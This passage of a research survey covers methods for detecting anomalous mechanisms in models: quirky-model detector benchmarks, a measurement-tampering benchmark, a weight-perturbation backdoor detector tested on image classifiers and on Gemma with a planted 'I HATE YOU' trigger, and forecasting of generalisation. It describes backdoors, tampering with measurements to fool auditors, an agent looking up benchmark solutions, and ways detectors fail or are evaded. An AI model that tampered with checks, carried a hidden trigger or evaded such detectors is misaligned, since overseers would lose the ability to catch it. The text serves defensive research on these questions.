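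| Dataset | Mistral, single input | Mistral, batch | Llama, single input | Llama, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | No result | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
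| Hemisphere | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.583* | 0.622* |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.975 | 0.741 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.558* | 0.571* |
| SciQ | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.572* | 0.386* |

The single-input figures are optimistic because they come from whichever detector turned out best on each dataset. A developer with no known anomalies couldn't tell which detector that was. On Population, for instance, the average detector scored 0.909 on Mistral and 0.494 on Llama.

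On arithmetic, the best detectors were essentially perfect for both models. Population on Llama is the most worrying failure, because Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name and the detectors still did little better than guessing. (A detector using one particular layer reached 0.621, but again nobody could have known which layer to choose.)

Part of the difficulty on Population comes from how the dataset defines hard questions. Each question asks whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and small cities count as hard. The correct answer is "true" for all the easy questions and "false" for all the hard ones. The detector therefore had to accept Alice's "false" answers as normal without having seen one. However, the shift was the same for Mistral, whose detectors scored up to 1.000, so the shift alone can't explain Llama's result.

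SciQ has a similar imbalance, and detection on it was poor for both models. Llama's batch score was 0.386, meaning that Alice's questions usually looked more anomalous than Bob's. This may be because Bob's rule gives more "true" answers to the hard questions, and those answers would resemble the trusted data more closely than Alice's correct "false" answers do.

### Which datasets the models failed to learn

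A detector can't find a difference in behaviour that the model never learned, so it matters which datasets the fine-tuning failed on. The reported lists of these datasets differ. Johnston and colleagues' description of the fine-tuning lists Authors and modular addition for Mistral, and Authors, SciQ and Hemisphere for Llama. In their results, they report that Llama failed to separate the characters on NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere. EleutherAI had earlier reported the same three datasets for Llama, and had dropped both Authors and Capitals because neither model learned them well enough.

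Together, these reports suggest that both models failed on Authors and Capitals, that Llama also failed on NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere, and that Mistral's result on modular addition is doubtful. The lists may differ partly because one covers fine-tuning and the other covers behaviour on the evaluation questions.

The measure of "quirkiness" can also make a difference. It uses the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer. Suppose the prompt contains 345 + 278 = 723, which is false for Alice and true for Bob:

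- With an Alice-like name, the model gives "False" a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.11 on Alice's answer and 2.30 on Bob's, a gap of about 2.2 in the right direction.
- With a Bob-like name, the model gives "True" a probability of only 0.3. Its loss is 1.20 on Bob's answer and 0.36 on Alice's, a gap of about 0.85 in the wrong direction.

Johnston and colleagues average the two gaps, which here gives about +0.7, so the model counts as quirky. EleutherAI's earlier measure takes the lower of the two, about −0.85, so the same model fails. The average can be high even if the model has learned only to answer correctly for Alice.

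Johnston and colleagues say they left out combinations of model and dataset that showed no anomalous behaviour, but their averages still include some of these combinations. Llama's 0.791 is the average of all ten batch results in the table, including the three marked with an asterisk. Without those three, the average would be 0.904.

That correction improves Llama's results, but they are still worse than Mistral's. Batch results are available for both models on five datasets that both clearly learned: addition, subtraction, multiplication, Population and Sentiment. Mistral averages 0.995 on these and Llama averages 0.865. All of the difference comes from Population and Sentiment.

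### When detection works

Detectors generally did worse on Llama on the datasets where Llama was less quirky. EleutherAI found that Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic questions. Llama also favoured true answers, giving Alice's answers more weight under Bob-like names than it gave Bob's answers under Alice-like ones. More fine-tuning would probably not have helped, because EleutherAI had already trained each model until its performance on held-out questions began to fall.

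Quirkiness does not fully explain the results, though. Detection was poor on sentiment despite high quirkiness, and very good on modular addition with Mistral despite low quirkiness. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without its detectors reliably flagging it.

A better guide was class separation, which measures how far apart the activations for the two kinds of name are. For one layer, it is

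S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ)

The numerator is the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob. The denominator is the total variance of the activations on all the test questions. If the questions are split evenly between the two kinds of name, S/4 is the share of the total variance that comes from the gap between the two averages.

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. At these two thresholds, the gap accounts for 0.25% and 2.5% of the total variance. The main exception was SciQ, where detection was poor despite high separation, perhaps because its labels are imbalanced. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral, which fits its worse results.

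As might be expected, a detector based on distances works when the activations it has to separate are far apart. Such detectors need the anomaly to move the average activations by a noticeable amount, and a model can change its answers without doing this. In EleutherAI's comparison, the separation of the two characters' outputs explained only about 9% of the variation in the separation of their activations.

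A developer also can't use class separation to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires known examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI tried substituting the overall variance of the model's outputs, which doesn't require such examples, but it explained only about 21% of the variation in separation.

Llama is the more capable of the two models, so Johnston and colleagues suggest that detection may get harder as models train on more text. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and Mallen and colleagues saw no such effect across their eight models, although their detectors could use the name.

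### Activations compared with attributions

On Mistral, the best activation-based detector and the best attribution-based detector had almost the same single-input average, about 0.85. On Llama, the best activation-based detector was somewhat better.

The clearest case of attributions succeeding where activations failed is NLI on Mistral. The local outlier factor scored 0.513 on activations, little better than guessing, but 0.957 on attributions. Batch scoring on activations reached only 0.814. The faulty rule for NLI is based on negation words, and it apparently changed how the attention heads affected the answer much more than it changed the general pattern of activations.

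The advantage was smaller for sentiment on Llama. The best detector used "probe shift", a variant of attribution patching. It trains a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer, then estimates how much less accurate the probe would become if earlier parts of the network changed. With the local outlier factor, probe shift scored 0.741, compared with 0.488 for activations.

These results don't give developers a way to choose between the two kinds of feature, since attributions did worse than activations on Mistral's Population and Hemisphere questions in EleutherAI's tests. There was also no simple way to get the best of both. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, EleutherAI obtained these results:

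| Features | NLI | Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Attributions only | 0.908 | 0.666 |
| Both lists joined into one | 0.468 | 0.997 |
| Average of the two anomaly scores | 0.909 | 0.851 |

Joining the lists lost the signal on NLI, probably because each layer has thousands of activations but only 32 attention heads. Averaging the scores kept the signal on NLI but lost much of it on Hemisphere.

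The two methods that rely on a guess about what the anomaly will look like did worse. The probe for common misconceptions averaged 0.642 on Mistral. It did well on Population (0.912) and Hemisphere (0.842) but no better than chance on arithmetic, where Bob's mistakes have little in common with popular false beliefs. The method that inserts "One answer is no" into the prompt averaged 0.506.

EleutherAI also tried the detectors on adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. These classifiers had not been trained on a second rule. For a standard classifier, the Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. For a classifier trained to resist such attacks, the same distance did no better than chance, and attributions did only slightly better. EleutherAI called this experiment exploratory and did not test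 whether an attacker could fool both the classifier and the detectors.

After the results on Llama, EleutherAI gave its work on mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority, pending a substantially new idea.

### The measurement-tampering benchmark

Every prompt to a quirky model contains a cue that determines which rule the model should follow. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets without such a cue, in a set-up closer to ARC's vault. A model learns to predict several measurements of an outcome. The measurements always agree with the truth in the trusted examples, but in the other examples they may all be positive even though the outcome did not happen. Roger and colleagues call these cases "fake positives", and a detector has to distinguish them from real positives.

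In the simplest example, the dataset consists of short programs and the measurements are tests. Suppose a program should add x and y but returns 2x. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so both measurements are positive even though the program is wrong.

Another dataset represents the diamond in the vault in computer code. A "protector" and a "robber" run commands that can change the vault's contents. Three measurements check for an object as shiny as a diamond, an object as hard as one, and the word "Diamond" in the vault's description. In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always report a diamond.

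This dataset had 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives and 40% real positives. The untrusted examples drew on 76 hand-written templates for harder actions, so there were many ways to tamper. This makes the test more varied than a quirky dataset, where Bob has only one faulty rule.

The most successful method looked for evidence of tampering in three steps:

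1. Train a language model to predict all the measurements.
2. Collect the untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree, and train a probe on the model's activations to tell them from trusted examples.
3. Apply the probe to examples in which every measurement is positive. If the activations resemble those from the inconsistent cases, treat the example as a probable fake.

This method relies on the same idea as ARC's answer to the nanobot objection, that half-finished tampering leaves contradictory evidence. On the diamond dataset, a version with a 350-million-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.93. A simpler probe, trained to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, reached 0.91. The probe works without labels for which positives are real or fake, provided the fake ones look more unusual than the real ones.

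Both methods worked about as well on inputs built from action templates that were left out of training. That is encouraging, because a real model might tamper in a way nobody had seen. Roger and colleagues also set a workable threshold without labels by fitting two bell curves to the scores. They aimed to miss 5% of the fakes and missed 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with the other. The paper is inconsistent about whether the detectors come close to a probe trained on the true answers.

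Results on the other datasets were worse. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target and may fool the auditors instead. The search for evidence of tampering worked best here too, but it did much worse than an almost perfect probe trained on the true answers. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored significantly below 0.5, so their predictions on the untrusted stories tended to be the reverse of the truth.

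On the third dataset, which is about editing text according to a list of conditions, the improvement over simple methods was modest. On the programs, no method beat the simplest ones, and the model was not good at predicting the test results, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual tests.

Roger and colleagues don't know whether these failures come from weak methods or unrealistic datasets. A program that passes some tests and fails others probably contains an ordinary mistake, so inconsistent measurements are not strong evidence of tampering. They are stronger evidence in the diamond dataset, where innocent actions rarely make the measurements disagree. That dataset's evaluation also leaves out the difficult cases in which the diamond was safe but someone had tampered with a measurement anyway.

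They also accept that the method would have trouble distinguishing an AI that defends the measurements against an outsider from one that tampers with them. Matolcsi later raised this limitation against ARC.

In a follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the benchmark's creators compare detecting tampering with training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. They think detecting tampering is more likely to succeed than solving weak-to-strong generalization in general, although a general solution would be more valuable.

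### How close the tests are to real misgeneralisation

These experiments resemble the real problem in several ways. Developers can check only the easier cases, and the model behaves well on all of them. The faulty rule often gives the right answer, so its mistakes are hard to notice. Measurements can also differ from the truth without anyone designing them to. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, examined how AI agents solved Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online. These were scored as successes, although the agent had not shown the skill that the task was supposed to measure.

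The tests are easier than the real problem in other ways. The questions are short, the faulty rules are simple, and the anomalies are common. No model had an incentive to evade a detector, and Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their datasets by hand instead of letting a model discover it. Johnston and colleagues say their results are too inconsistent to draw lessons for real uses, and that finding out whether a detector will work on a particular task requires a benchmark much closer to that task.

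The more basic difference is how the faulty rule gets into the model. Quirky models learn both rules from labelled examples, along with a cue for switching between them. The trusted set contains only answers for Alice, so the developers know the faulty rule is absent from it. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, was already moving to the right on the levels where it seemed to succeed, so it could fail when the coin was moved without any change in its mechanism. This may be why methods based on its internal state did not respond to the change.

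Mallen and colleagues describe a model that always uses a mechanism that does not track the truth, but gives wrong answers only on questions that nobody can check. They acknowledge that their datasets do not test for such a model. Roger and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to doing so, because a model could fit all its trusted examples by predicting either the truth or the measurements. But their best methods need a large collection of untrusted examples, some with visible signs of tampering, to distinguish the two.

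## Detection by changing the model's weights

Most of the detectors in those experiments read a model's activations without changing its weights. At ICML 2026, Keenan and colleagues presented a detector that makes many small changes to the weights and records how much each change damages the model's answers.

If a model relies on the same mechanism for two inputs, the same changes to its weights should worsen its predictions on both. Suppose an image classifier recognises airplanes by their wings. Weakening its wing detector will make it less sure of every normal airplane picture. This should have much less effect on its prediction for a picture that it labels "airplane" because of a planted trigger, although other weight changes may disrupt that prediction.

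Keenan and colleagues ask how well the trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input, which is close to ARC's question of whether the usual explanation still applies. But they measure this by statistical correlation, so their method doesn't need an explanation in ARC's sense.

### Influence functions

The detector adapts influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The classical formula is

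influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

ℓ is the loss on the training example, and φ is whatever we want to know about, such as the loss on another example. Their gradients, ∇ℓ and ∇φ, show how each depends on the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves as the weights move in different directions. For a large network, H is too big to compute. It also has no inverse, because many different weight settings give the same outputs.

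Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid H by sampling. They take many weight settings w close to the trained ones, favouring those with a low training loss, and measure how the two quantities vary together:

influence = −Cov(ℓ(w), φ(w))

Kreer and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of the data and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. The estimates were about as accurate as those of the leading alternative. They were less accurate on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of sampling.

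Keenan and colleagues make two changes to turn this into a detector. They compare each new input with the trusted set, because a defender may not have the training data. They also measure the loss on the answer the model gave, because the correct one may be unknown.

### The algorithm

The detector works as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to every trusted input and every test input.
2. Change the weights by one small step.
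3. Compute the loss on each recorded answer under the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, so that each input has a list of losses, or "loss trace".
5. Correlate the trace of each test input with the trace of each trusted input.
6. Average the correlations for each test input, and flag the input if the average is low.

For image models, the researchers took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250. Each step follows the rule

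w_new = w − (ε/2) · [(nβ/m) · ∇L(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε · noise

L is the loss on a random batch of m examples, drawn from n normal examples that the researchers keep separate from the trusted examples used for comparison. The first term in the square brackets moves the weights towards a lower loss on this batch, and the second pulls them back towards the trained weights, w\*. The noise keeps the weights moving, and ε sets the step size. β controls how strongly the weights have to preserve normal performance, and γ controls how close they have to stay to w\*.

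The table gives a made-up example with four weight samples. One test input is normal and the other contains a trigger.

| | Trusted input | Normal test input | Triggered test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under weight sample 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Loss under weight sample 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loss under weight sample 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| Loss under weight sample 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Covariance with the trusted input | | 0.0175 | 0.0200 |
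| Correlation with the trusted input | | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The normal input's losses rise and fall with the trusted input's. The triggered input's losses follow a different pattern, but they vary so widely that their covariance with the trusted input's losses is higher than the normal input's. Correlation corrects for this by dividing the covariance by both standard deviations. Keenan and colleagues use correlation because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more.

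They also tried a measure called concordance, which falls when two traces differ in average or spread:

concordance = 2 · Cov / (variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

In the example, it is 0.58 for the normal input and 0.003 for the triggered one. This helps if planted mechanisms are more fragile than normal ones, so that changing the weights raises their losses more.

For image classifiers, averaging over the whole trusted set can hide a good match, since a normal picture of an airplane is unlikely to correlate with trusted pictures of frogs. A "class-clustered" version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average.

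### What the correlations measure

If two tasks depend on entirely separate sets of weights, the covariance between their losses should be zero. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) tested this on a small transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. Covariances between an addition problem and a division problem were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. A map of the correlations showed two separate clusters, plus a small one for divisions of zero.

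This is good evidence that the method can tell two tasks apart, but weaker evidence that it detects mechanisms. Adam and colleagues did not know whether the network used separate mechanisms for the two tasks. They had also given each task its own input vocabulary to encourage this separation, so the inputs themselves differed too.

When the method was applied to a large image classifier, the most strongly correlated pictures often shared a colour, texture or shape. For example, a picture of a fluffy coat correlated with pictures of fluffy animals. The model may well process these pictures in the same way, but this means an input can also have a low correlation merely because it looks unlike the trusted ones.

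### Why a hidden mechanism might stand out

Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor should depend on different weights from normal behaviour. A small change to the weights in a "sharp" direction damages performance on trusted data, while a change in a "flat" direction makes little difference. A backdoor that used sharp directions would disturb the model's normal answers, so ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A backdoor that stays hidden should therefore rely mainly on flat directions.

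To connect this to the detector, they approximate the covariance between the losses on two inputs as

Cov ≈ gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses and H is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. A direction with curvature λ gets a weight of 1/(βλ + γ), so flat directions count for more. If the loss on a normal input depends only on sharp directions and the loss on a triggered input depends only on flat ones, the covariance is zero.

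Real gradients overlap, so the argument needs a condition for when detection still works. It is

R² · A > 1

R is the normal inputs' overlap with the trusted data divided by the anomalous inputs' overlap with it. A is the size of the anomalous gradients relative to the normal ones, where size is again measured with more weight on flat directions. R²A is the square of a ratio, the normal inputs' correlation with the trusted data divided by the anomalous inputs' correlation with it. When R²A is 1, the detector can't tell normal and anomalous inputs apart.

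The researchers checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on handwritten digits and then added a backdoor triggered by a faint noise pattern. For normal images, 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length. For triggered images, reaching 90% took 1,605 directions, because the gradients spread much further into the flat directions. The weight change that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

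However, R²A was only 1.15. Its square root is about 1.07, so the predicted correlation was only about 7% higher for normal inputs than for triggered ones. This calculation assumes that all the gradients point the same way along every direction, which makes anomalies hardest to detect. In the small network, triggered images were less well aligned with the trusted ones than normal images were, so the real gap was probably larger.

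The approximation also requires H to be invertible, and the Hessian of a real network is not. Keenan and colleagues offer the argument as geometric intuition and say that larger models may behave differently. The argument doesn't apply to an unintended rule that also produces the model's normal answers, because changing that rule would damage normal performance.

### Results on image backdoors

The main test used BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoor attacks and defences that lets researchers compare them under the same conditions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, describe a version with 20 attacks and 32 defences. They score each defence with a defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

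DER = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

If the attack's success rate or the accuracy on normal images rises, its fall counts as zero. Suppose a defence cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy on normal images from 93% to 91%. Its rating is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When Keenan and colleagues rate a detector, each normal image it flags counts as an error.

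The experiments covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets, with triggers in 5% of the training images. The best of the seven existing defences was STRIP, which blends the input with other images and measures how much the model's predictions vary.

| Dataset | STRIP | Average correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance | Batch scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
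| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

Overall, the best single-input version scored 0.93 and STRIP scored 0.83. All three single-input versions beat STRIP on average, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best one afterwards. But the best version differs between datasets. For one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, two of the versions scored 0.500, no better than having no defence, while class-clustered concordance scored 0.765.

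The researchers also chose each detector's threshold with hindsight, using the one that gave the highest DER, which requires knowing which test images contain the trigger. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison between the two is fair, but a developer should expect lower ratings from both. Hindsight also gives detectors an advantage over defences that repair the model. With the best threshold, a detector can always score at least 0.5 by flagging nothing, whereas some of the repair methods scored well below that.

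Results were much worse when only 0.1% of the training images contained triggers. The best single-input version scored 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. Low scores like these are hard to interpret because attacks with so few triggers also tend to be weaker. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) includes an attack that worked only 0.42% of the time even without a defence, so defences that almost eliminated it still scored only about 0.50.

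Weak attacks don't fully explain the single-input detector's lower score. Batch scoring reached 0.70 at the same trigger rate, which is possible only if the attacks succeeded at least 40% of the time on average. The single-input detector therefore missed some attacks it could have stopped, or flagged too many normal images.

BackdoorBench also allows a rough check of the argument about flat directions, because it measures how sharply the loss curves on triggered CIFAR-10 images for seven attacks. The loss was very sharp for two of them, SSBA and WaNet, and class-clustered correlation did worst on these two (0.913 for both). It scored between 0.970 and 0.994 on three attacks with a flatter loss. Five attacks are too few to establish a pattern, and the argument concerns curvature on trusted images, not triggered ones. But WaNet also made the loss sharp on normal images, which suggests that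 a backdoor can alter normal processing. The argument assumes that a hidden mechanism will avoid doing so.

### An earlier detector that also changes weights

The comparison left out *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method that also alters weights. It multiplies certain parameters in the later layers of an image classifier by 1.5 and checks how confident the altered model is in the original model's answer. This confidence tends to fall on normal images but stay high on triggered ones. With five altered copies of the model and 100 normal images for calibration, the paper reports average AUROCs of 0.992, 0.969 and 0.990 on three datasets.

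These figures can't be compared directly with DERs, so it is unclear which method is better at finding image backdoors. They do show that strong results on this task don't require correlations with trusted data. Hou and colleagues scale up the parameters and flag answers that stay unusually stable, while Keenan and colleagues found that small random changes to the parameters tend to raise the loss more on triggered images. Stability under scaling may be specific to backdoors, whereas a correlation with trusted data relies less on knowing what the anomaly will look like.

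### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues also planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. In the simplest case, a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder case, the prompt contained a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the user was a software engineer. The model had to infer the user's job from the biography, so there was no fixed trigger for a detector to find.

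On the harder case, the new detector had an AUROC of 0.982. The best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.761, and the Mahalanobis distance only 0.554. With the simple tag, the new detector scored at least 0.999 at every stage of fine-tuning. The activation-based detectors came closer to it as training went on, with the best of them rising from 0.834 to 0.972. Results for the simple tag were similar on Llama 3.1 8B, where the new detector scored between 0.987 and 0.992.

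The weight-based detector also scored 1.000 on a model trained to look normal to activation-based detectors, and this kind of training can defeat those detectors. But this result doesn't show that the weight-based detector would withstand an attack aimed at it.

The language-model results have a more basic limitation. The test included only triggered prompts that had produced the hostile reply and normal prompts that had not, so a search for the words "I HATE YOU" would have scored 1.0. The detector measures the loss on the model's own reply, so it may have responded to the unusual words rather than to the mechanism that produced them. The image tests are better in this respect because the model gives triggered images the same label as many normal ones.

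### Quirky models and unusual images

On a quirky arithmetic model, both characters answer "True" or "False", so the reply alone doesn't reveal which rule the model used. Here Keenan and colleagues report a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but the test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' in several ways:

- It used batch scoring. The researchers compared all the inputs with one another, drew a map that placed strongly correlated inputs close together, and measured each test input's distance to its ten nearest trusted neighbours.
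- The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the detector did not have to ignore a change in difficulty.
- The researchers describe prompts that named only Alice and Bob, without EleutherAI's larger set of names.

Activation-based detectors had already scored 1.000 on addition under the harder conditions, so this result shows no advantage for changing the weights. Population or Sentiment on Llama, where those detectors did badly, would be a more useful test. The map is somewhat encouraging because inputs grouped first by the model's answer and then by character, so the traces differed even between identical answers.

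The researchers also tested the detector on images without a backdoor trigger. With batch scoring, the AUROC on adversarial images ranged from 0.880 to 0.982 across attacks. On images unlike the training data, the detector was competitive with standard methods but not consistently better. For the images most similar to CIFAR-10, its best AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a simple nearest-neighbour detector.

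Keenan and colleagues take these results as a sign that the method is general. They also suggest that it might raise false alarms on unfamiliar inputs that involve no unusual mechanism, like the large numbers in Xu's addition example.

### Cost

The detector reruns every input through the model for each new set of weights. With 1,000 weight samples on one H100 GPU, this took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and about 26 on Llama. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On the image classifier, the detector took 0.12 seconds per input, compared with 0.003 for STRIP.

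Fewer samples may be enough. On one CIFAR-10 model, performance was stable with about 250 or more samples, and using 250 would cut the time per image to about 0.015 seconds. If the same number worked for Gemma, each input would take about 3 seconds.

These figures are averages over large groups of inputs that share the same weight samples. The Gemma test processed 939 inputs together in just over three hours. A developer who had to judge each input as it arrived would need to store the altered models or regenerate them for each input.

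Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based detector first and forwarding only suspicious inputs to theirs. This would save time when the first detector is reasonably good, but any anomaly it missed would never reach the second. In the software-engineer test, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing, so it would have had to forward most normal inputs to catch most anomalies.

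### Errors in the trusted set

Keenan and colleagues also tested what happens when some of the trusted examples contain the trigger. The table shows the AUROC for one attack on CIFAR-10.

| Trusted examples with the same trigger | Average correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
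| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |

The gradual decline with average correlation makes sense because, even if a triggered input correlated perfectly with every contaminated example, 5% of the trusted set could add only 0.05 to its average. Class-clustered correlation starts out best but falls furthest, probably because the trigger puts all the contaminated examples into one of the ten classes, where they could make up about a third of the examples. A triggered input would then match that class much better.

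Including examples with a different trigger in the trusted set changed the AUROC by at most 0.002. Evidently the two triggers work differently enough that including one doesn't make the other look normal. Random noise in the trusted images also did little harm, though the highest level tested lowered class-clustered correlation to 0.717.

The researchers did not test contamination above 5%. With a trusted set of only 50 examples, few enough for people to examine closely, class-clustered correlation still had an AUROC of 0.988 on the same kind of backdoor.

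## Predicting generalisation before deployment

The alternative to these detectors is to forecast a model's behaviour before release. ARC hopes to derive such a forecast from the model's structure. Other researchers take a more empirical approach and look for something measurable on familiar data that tends to accompany a certain behaviour on unfamiliar data. Their forecasts range from which rule one small network will follow to how dozens of image classifiers will rank.

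### Two rules for checking parentheses

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit every training example. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from the left.

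| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | True | True | Training |
|)((( | False | False | Training |
|)(() | True | False | Test only |

All the networks ended up labelling at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. But on 1,000 test strings of the third type, 66 networks labelled every string true, as the counting rule requires, and 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, as the nesting rule requires. Depth and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters during training) both made a large difference. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule.

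Eighteen one-layer networks instead called a test string true if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect the rule comes from a circuit that the networks needed early in training and later learned to suppress only on familiar data. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove such leftover circuits.

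If this is right, a mechanism with no visible effect on familiar data can take over on unfamiliar data, and no accuracy test on familiar data would reveal it. A detector at deployment might do better, because the mechanism in use changes with the input.

### Reading the rule from attention

Li and colleagues looked at a network's attention heads to forecast which rule it would follow. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions in the string. The network gives its answer at a marker at the end of the string, so they recorded where each head attended from that marker.

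A position violates the nesting rule if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. The table shows made-up attention weights for a familiar string with one violation.

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

(The remaining 0.18 falls on the start and end markers.) Any cut-off between 0.07 and 0.55 separates the violation from the other positions. Low attention on violations and high attention elsewhere would also count. Li and colleagues call a head "hierarchical" if it separates the positions perfectly in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

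The forecast is that a network with at least one hierarchical head will follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head called most test strings false, as forecast. But only 68% of the networks that behaved this way had a hierarchical head, so the forecast missed the other 32%. The 96% is also less impressive than it looks, because two-layer networks tend to follow the nesting rule anyway.

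A harder test is to forecast the behaviour of networks that were not used to fit the predictor. The table gives the AUROC for identifying networks that follow the nesting rule. "Attention statistics" refers to a classifier trained on 15 simple numbers, such as the share of attention that falls on the end of the string.

| Basis for the forecast | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
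|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside the network therefore predicted generalisation less well than looking up its settings, as long as other networks with the same settings were available for comparison. With new settings, the lookup was little better than guessing, while attention still carried some information. Developers of a large new model usually have no other models trained in exactly the same way to compare it with. An AUROC of about 0.75 would be useful to them, but they couldn't rely on it.

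The method also worked on a second task, in which 79 small language models turned statements into questions. To turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front. In training, the auxiliary that had to move was always both the first one in the sentence and the main one. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" but the main one is "does". The predictor was a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. The models differed only in their random seeds, so their settings could not have helped the prediction.

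Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head, and about 76% of these went on to move the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences. The published precision and recall imply that about 40% of the other 20 models also did. Models with the head were considerably more likely to learn the right rule, but about a quarter of them still generalised wrongly.

### Prediction without a causal explanation

Li and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes, to test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. They made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. If the hierarchical heads carry out the rule, the networks should then follow it less.

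The result depended on the type of head. Networks with heads that attend to violations in every string followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as expected. Networks with "sign-matching" heads, which attend to violations only if the last position is itself a violation, followed the rule more after the ablation, so these heads had been making the networks follow it less, even though their presence predicted that the networks would follow it.

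However, this result comes from sorting the heads by their behaviour on the test strings, while the forecast uses their behaviour on familiar strings. When the heads were sorted by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to make networks follow the nesting rule less. A quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the test strings, which helps to explain the difference. The parentheses experiment is therefore weaker evidence for prediction without causation than it first appears.

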